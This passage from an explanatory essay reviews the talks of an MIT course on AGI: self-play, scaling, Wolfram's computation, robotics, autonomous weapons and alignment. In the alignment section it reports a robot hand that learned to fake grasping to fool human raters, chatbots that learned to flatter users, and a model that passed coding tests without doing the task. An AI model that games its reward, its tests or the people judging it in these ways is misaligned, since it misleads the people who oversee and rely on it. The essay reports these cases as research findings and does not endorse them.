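The method helps only if the agent's failures are varied. An arm that never touches the box learns only that the box stays where it is. For the lifting task, the researchers started half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper, though they later found another way. They also defined each goal in advance as a position for the object. Sutskever thought the big open question was where an agent would get higher-level goals. The method is still in use. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with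 a system that learns rules about the effects of its actions.

### Turning computing power into data

Sutskever was most excited about self-play. His oldest example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in 1992. It learned by playing against itself, with a network of at most 80 hidden units, and it found strategies that expert players had missed. Sutskever overstated its success when he said it had beaten the world champion. Tesauro reported that it played at close to the level of the best human players.

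OpenAI's own researchers built the wrestling agents. Two simulated humanoids stood in a ring, and each tried to knock the other over or push it out. The winner got 1,000 points, the loser lost 1,000, and both lost 1,000 in a draw. The agents learned to wrestle, and a trained wrestler could also keep its balance when the researchers removed its opponent and applied large random forces to it.

Sutskever told the class that the wrestlers knew nothing about standing or balance and had only the competition to learn from. But Bansal and colleagues, who include Sutskever, report that the agents also got rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving during roughly the first 10–15% of training. The researchers gradually reduced these rewards to zero over that period. Without them, an agent moving at random would almost never win.

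Self-play is also supposed to give each agent an opponent of about its own strength. But when both agents trained against each other's latest version, one could pull ahead early and the other would never catch up. The researchers fixed this by training each agent against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

OpenAI's bot for one-against-one matches in the video game Dota 2 went from random play to beating the world champion in about five months. When someone asked whether the match was fair, Sutskever acknowledged that computers react faster. But he added that a professional who tested the bot had copied one of its tricks and used it to beat a stronger player. In 2019, a later OpenAI system beat the world champions at five against five, with a limited choice of characters.

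Sutskever concluded from this that "self-play allows you to turn compute into data." Every game produces a new record of moves with a known winner, so more processors mean more training data. That is true for games, as Kurzweil had also told the class. Self-play requires a world that a computer can simulate quickly and a clear way to tell who won. Sutskever admitted that nobody knew how to get from skill at a game to tasks that people want done.

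He then speculated about where self-play could lead. Human brains grew quickly over the past two million years, and he thought this was because survival had come to depend on one's standing in the tribe. Among others with large brains, having a slightly larger one is an advantage. A society of artificial agents might likewise develop language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. If general intelligence can emerge in such a society, and the agents improve as fast as the Dota bot did, their competence should rise very rapidly.

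The second "if" is a big assumption, because there is no score for how well an agent understands justice, whereas Dota has exact rules and a winner. The general-purpose models of 2026 also got their language much more directly, from text written by people. By November 2025, Sutskever himself had become more doubtful. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the old kind of self-play was "too narrow" because it mostly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thought it had survived in other forms, such as debates between models, or one model checking another's work for mistakes.

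### "Surprisingly far"

Sutskever made his best prediction in reply to an audience member who called the state of language models "pretty abysmal" and asked what to do about it. He agreed that it was far from great, but said that simply making existing models bigger and deeper would go "surprisingly far". He imagined a model with a thousand layers, which nobody yet had the computing power to train.

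GPT-1 had 12 layers and about 117 million weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion weights. It could translate, answer questions and write short articles without being trained separately for each task. Its successors can prove new theorems, so the main prediction held up well.

Sutskever was less accurate about the details. Models didn't need a thousand layers. He had also said they might not need a lot more data, but they did. In 2022, DeepMind found that a model trained on more text could outperform one four times its size. Later models improved through other kinds of training as well as scale.

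In the same answer, he said it seemed "patently wrong" to train a model and then freeze it. He said training is the part that can learn almost anything, and people were discarding that ability when they put the model to use. He expected a further boost from both training and extra computation during use.

The extra computation has been a clear success. Since 2024, companies have sold models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these do much better at mathematics and programming. Continued training has made less progress. Companies still mostly release models with fixed weights, which adapt to a user by reading the conversation and saved notes. Sutskever was still arguing for continued training in 2025, when he told Patel that a superintelligent system might start out like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

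He also said in that interview that the age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research, "just with big computers". The supply of text for training is finite, and he didn't believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought the deeper problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but will probably have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours.

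This is less of a reversal than it sounds. Sutskever had said in 2018 that something fundamental was missing from deep learning, and a method can go surprisingly far without going all the way. He also had a stake in the new view, because by then he was running Safe Superintelligence, which was betting on new ideas against rivals with more money. Models have continued to improve quickly since the interview, but companies have used new methods as well as more computing power, and it is hard to separate their effects.

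### Knowledge plus computation

In *Computational Universe*, Wolfram offered a very different way to answer questions, which was to combine built-in knowledge with calculation. Wolfram Alpha, which he launched in 2009, works this way. Around 1980, he had believed that a machine that could answer questions about the world would have to work like a brain, but he tried neural networks and got nothing interesting out of them.

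Wolfram asked it about the ISS. The system has to identify the space station, not a file format, as the likely meaning. It looks up the station's orbit, which comes from radar tracking, then solves the equations of motion to find where the station is now and when it will next rise over Boston. Wolfram called this a way to "cheat", since the program uses 300 years of physics instead of reasoning out the answer as a person might.

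The approach gives exact answers but takes a lot of work. Wolfram's company had covered a few thousand subjects, and a complicated one could take a year. Attempts to automate the process fully had failed, because without human experts "you simply get it wrong". The system could also misinterpret a question. When Wolfram asked for the number of MIT students divided by the population of Cambridge, it divided by the number of students at Cambridge University.

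His larger argument was that very simple programs can do very complicated things. His favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left one is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. Starting from one black cell, the first six rows are:

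```
. . . . . # . . . . .
. . . . # # # . . . .
. . . # # . . # . . .
. . # # . # # # # . .
. # # . . # . . . # .
# # . # # # # . # # #
```

The left edge stays fairly regular, but the middle column looks random, and Wolfram's company used it for years to generate random numbers.

With some rules, you can skip ahead. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if any of the three cells above it is black, so after a million steps the row has exactly 2,000,001 black cells. Wolfram thinks rule 30 has no such shortcut, so you have to run every step. He calls this computational irreducibility and expects it to be common. He presented it as a principle with a good deal of evidence behind it, not as a theorem.

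Wolfram was also much more hopeful than Sutskever about searching for programs. He had searched as many as trillions of them and used some of the results in his software. Their views are compatible because Wolfram looked for tiny programs that did something useful, while Sutskever wanted one that could account for a large body of data. Such a program would be far too long to find by trying every possibility. Wolfram expected exhaustive search and neural networks to merge eventually.

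Wolfram argued that there is no sharp line between intelligence and other computation, and that even the weather performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's. If he is right, engineers don't need to find something unique to intelligence to build AGI. But the weather can't answer people's questions, so engineers still have to find the right computation and connect it to human goals. Wolfram Alpha can't do that by itself, because people have to add each new subject. It has turned out to be more useful as a tool for other systems. In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT send questions to it, and language models now often write and run programs to get exact answers.

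### Robots that can take a push

Raibert was working on the part of the problem that Sutskever's simulations left out. In *Boston Dynamics*, he explained that a robot's behavior depends on the energy stored in its springs and its motion as well as on its computer, so his team designed the hardware and the control software together. They divided the control problem among many simple controllers, each for a different range of situations, and made these robust enough that higher-level planning could ignore small disturbances. They then tested the robots until they broke, repaired them and tried again. In trials of home delivery, the robots could handle 70% to 80% of the stairs and entrances they encountered. The team used very little machine learning, though Raibert expected to use more soon, probably to improve how they divided up the situations. Boston Dynamics has since used reinforcement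 learning to improve how its robot dog walks. Kirsner (2025), in *Marc Raibert on the Converging Fields of AI and Robotics*, reports that Raibert said in October 2024 that robots had come a long way physically but were about as dumb as doorknobs or toasters.

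## How did the course treat safety and ethics?

Fridman's criticism of black-box reasoning was also an argument about safety. In MIT's recording of the opening lecture, he calls the debate over what AGI would do to society "very important but over-represented". He considered safety and ethics fundamental, but thought it was "not constructive" to consider them without also looking hard at the methods.

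Fridman made two versions of this argument. One was that people should think about safety and methods together, which is easy to accept. The other was that they have to find out how hard AGI is to build before they consider its effects. This is harder to defend, partly because of other things he told the class.

Fridman criticized engineers who call themselves only scientists, and brought up the people who built nuclear weapons during the Second World War. He said some near-term harms were easy to prevent during engineering. He also warned that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, so the single breakthrough he thought possible could have widespread effects "overnight". If so, anyone who waits to see the method before thinking about its effects may have no time to act.

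Some safety work has to wait, because engineers can't test a system for faults, or decide what to monitor, until they know roughly how it works. Other problems can be seen much earlier. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Fridman made much the same point about modern deep learning, which Wiener knew nothing about. Fridman said that people write the loss functions, which are therefore "deeply flawed" once a system leaves the laboratory and has to deal with real pedestrians. Governments can also decide who pays for a crash, or whether a machine may choose whom to kill, without knowing what kind of program will be involved. So Fridman's argument is a good one against detailed predictions of how an AGI would behave, but a poor reason to put off general rules.

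### How many seconds is a collision worth?

The EthicalCar competition put a safety question into a loss function. It grew out of DeepTraffic, a game from Fridman's self-driving course in which students trained a car to get through traffic as fast as possible. For EthicalCar, Fridman added pedestrians who moved unpredictably and let students decide how to trade speed against pedestrian safety. He credited the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, and the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks people whom a driverless car should spare.

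Here is an invented example. A car can take 60 seconds over a trip, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, or 75 seconds, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The student picks a weight, w, which is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one collision. The loss for each way of driving is the time plus w times the chance of a collision:

| Weight of one collision (w) | Loss when driving fast | Loss when driving slowly | The trained car will drive |
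|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 60 + 10 = 70 | 75 + 1 = 76 | fast |
| 16,667 seconds | 76.7 | 76.7 | either way |
| 20,000 seconds | 60 + 20 = 80 | 75 + 2 = 77 | slowly |

The choice changes at about 16,700 seconds, or about 4.6 hours. Below that, the car takes ten times the risk to save 15 seconds.

Fridman told the class that weighing speed against harm in driving was an engineering question, not an ethical one. He noted that the US government and insurance companies already put a price on human life. He was right that engineers can't avoid the trade-off, because a car that moves at all carries some risk, and leaving harm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero. Engineers can also find what Fridman called the Pareto front, the set of ways to drive for which any gain in speed means more harm.

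But the training cannot determine which point on the front to choose. Government figures are of limited help. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.6 million. If an hour of delay costs $15, that equals 640,000 hours, or about 2.3 billion seconds, so a car that used this figure for fatal collisions would clearly drive slowly in the example. But the department bases its figure on what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, while in EthicalCar the passenger saves the time and the pedestrian bears the risk. Whether that is fair is an ethical question, which students answered when they picked a weight, regardless of what Fridman called it.

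### Who decides to fire?

Richard Moyes spoke about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. When a House of Lords committee asked him about definitions in 2023, he broadly agreed with another witness who had emphasized the decision to kill, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy*, Moyes (2018) acknowledged the military advantages of autonomous weapons, which can react faster than people, coordinate forces and keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. But he thought it was morally wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine, and he proposed a standard of "meaningful human control", under which people must keep real control over each use of force. The Future of Life Institute's *Six experts explain the killer robots debate* credits him with coining the phrase.

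The legal argument starts from the law of war, which applies to people. Someone who plans an attack has to distinguish fighters from civilians, and has to call it off if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A machine can't take responsibility for getting this wrong. A commander who sends out a weapon to search a large area for several days doesn't know where or when it will strike, and so can't judge each attack. In a 2016 paper, Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff wrote that control would require a predictable weapon and a user who has accurate information about the target and the surroundings, and a chance to intervene in time. Someone would also have to be accountable for the result.

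Moyes took questions for the last eight minutes. One was about anti-missile systems on warships, which fire automatically because a person would be too slow. Moyes thought people still had a reasonable amount of control over these systems, because an operator who understands the system decides when to turn it on and off, and commanders set the limits within which it attacks.

Under this answer, a person doesn't have to approve every shot, but the standard is harder to apply because it depends on how much firing counts as one use of force. Using a gun and its software to defend against missiles for half an hour on the open sea seems acceptable, but leaving the same system on for a week in a busy port does not. A treaty therefore has to limit where people use these machines, for how long and against what, rather than just ban a type of machine. The organisation Article 36, for example, objects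 to machines that target people, and Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) explain why in *Machines not targeting people*.

Another question was how engineers could make such systems safer. Moyes said simulations could help them think through the consequences, but it was hard to say how much modelling would be enough. Diplomats were still arguing about this in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Mexico's delegate asks for tests in realistic simulations because combat is unpredictable and the algorithms may be biased.

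Someone also asked whether the law could keep up. Moyes said the UN talks were slow because individual states could block them, though he hoped pressure from campaigners would hold governments back in the meantime. He was right about the talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva for a review conference but couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted broad support for binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

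The convention works by consensus, so 98 states were not enough. Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that an expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should have legal force.

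Moyes's phrase has been more successful than the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross used it that same week in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments.

### Teaching a goal with clicks

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Sutskever discussed it at the end of his talk, after describing how a society of competing agents might become intelligent. He thought it more likely than not that agents would eventually be "dramatically smarter than us", so people would need a way to tell them what to do.

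The method he presented came from Paul Christiano and others on OpenAI's safety team, working with DeepMind. It is useful when people know what they want but can't write it down as a reward. His example was a simulated leg that learned to do a backflip. A person watches two short clips of the leg and clicks on the one that looks more like a backflip. The computer uses the clicks to fit a reward function, a formula that gives higher scores to the kind of movement the person prefers. Reinforcement learning then trains the leg to earn as much of this reward as possible. The person compares clips of its new attempts, and the process repeats.

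To fit the reward function, the researchers assume that people usually choose the clip with the higher score, but not always:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the current reward function gives the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. The loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the person picks clip 1, and about 1.31 if they pick clip 2, in which case training changes the reward function more. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

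Sutskever said the backflip took about 500 clicks. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, gives the number as 900 and the time as less than an hour. Either number supports his broader point that a person can teach an unusual movement in one sitting, though the leg itself still needs a great deal of practice. Sutskever also showed a racing game in which people had taught a car to stay close to another car instead of trying to win.

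OpenAI had already found a serious weakness in training from human feedback in 2017. It tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people click to reward what they saw on camera. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Learning from human preferences is now a standard part of training chatbots. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions, with people ranking written answers instead of clips. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained in much the same way.

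The old weakness has grown along with it. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so models trained on their judgments learn to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training too hard on a reward fitted to human judgments can also make answers worse while their scores keep rising. People can't reliably compare two pieces of work they don't understand, which becomes a bigger problem as the models improve.

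Companies now also use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards don't depend on human taste, but they don't solve the underlying problem. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training had found ways to pass coding tests without doing the task.

Sutskever concluded that alignment "is a technical problem", while choosing the right goals would be "a very challenging political problem". When an audience member asked him more about the politics, he said he didn't have strong enough opinions. He expected the effects on society to be so overwhelming that a great many people would care, and said a few people at OpenAI were working on the question full time.

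The two problems are harder to separate than he implied. It matters little who judges a backflip, but a company training a chatbot for millions of people has to decide who compares the answers and what instructions to give them about politics, religion or medical advice. Those decisions shape the reward function, so the engineers are choosing goals while they solve the technical problem.

### "No subroutine"

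Kurzweil had less hope of a technical solution. An audience member said that his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, had led them to pay too little attention to disasters that could wipe out all the progress it predicted, and asked what people could do about such disasters. Kurzweil replied that technical safeguards were at least imaginable for biotechnology and nanotechnology, but that there was "no subroutine you can put in your AI software" to keep it safe. He said it was best to avoid a situation where a much smarter AI wants to destroy you, but that if you were in one, you should "find some AI that will be on your side".

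Kurzweil's model for avoiding the situation was the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. He said the rules had worked well and that biotechnology had harmed almost nobody. He mentioned one boy who had died in a gene therapy trial, but not the children in a French trial who developed leukaemia in the early 2000s. Still, the early fears about escaped organisms did not come true. Kurzweil added that AI researchers had since held their own Asilomar conference, and admitted that this approach was not foolproof.

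The comparison leaves out how the biologists' rules were enforced. The US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of funding, so a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant. The 23 principles from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI were voluntary, and private companies funded much of the leading AI research.

Kurzweil also expected people to merge with AI. There were already about three billion smartphones, and he thought it made little difference whether such devices were in people's pockets or their brains. This was his answer to films in which a small group of humans fights an AI for control. He added that people should practise liberty and democracy now, since the merged civilisation would grow out of today's society. But owning a phone doesn't give people control over its software. And the advice to find a friendly AI only works if somebody has already built one, a technical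 problem he thought had no sure solution.

### A constitution for machines

Wolfram came to the subject about 50 minutes in, when he asked what AI would be able to automate. His answer was everything people can describe, except goals. You can say the weather is trying to even out the temperature between the poles and the tropics, but that isn't a purpose in the human sense. Wolfram thought real purposes always trace back to people and their history, so it makes no sense to ask a computer to generate them. He said an AI without human goals is "just gonna do what it does".

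People therefore have to explain what they want, and Wolfram's example was "please be nice to us humans". He thought ordinary English was too imprecise for complicated instructions. Lawyers already write contracts in more formal English for this reason, and he wanted to write them in code that a computer can run. He hoped to extend his Wolfram Language so that people could write an "AI constitution" in it.

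This works well for a contract that pays someone on a certain date, because a program can check the date and the payment. It is much less clear what a program would check to find out whether an AI had been nice. Wolfram also believes, based on his work on simple programs, that you often can't tell what a program will do without running it. If he is right, even a perfectly precise constitution wouldn't let you predict whether an AI will keep to it.

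AI companies did adopt the idea of a constitution, but they wrote it in English. In 2022, Anthropic described how it trained a model to criticise and compare answers using a list of written principles. This replaced some of the human judgments in Sutskever's method. Language models understood ordinary sentences well enough for this to be useful, and the principles can stay vague where people are vague.

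### What the programme left out

None of the nine recordings is a lecture on AGI alignment. Sutskever gave it a few minutes, Wolfram somewhat less than ten, and Kurzweil discussed it because someone asked. Fridman had promised a speaker on bias and AI systems that don't discriminate, but MIT's selection includes no such talk.

That leaves Moyes's talk as the only one of the nine recordings (11%) mainly about risk. Later courses on how to build AGI haven't necessarily given risk a larger share of their time. Drori (2026) planned a 15-session graduate course at Yeshiva University with one session on AI safety (7%) and one on economic effects such as unemployment, which brings the total to 13%. Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, has offered a course about AGI's impact on humanity, the subject Fridman thought was over-represented. That course gave about a dozen of its 40 class days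 to topics such as control, risk, alignment and war.
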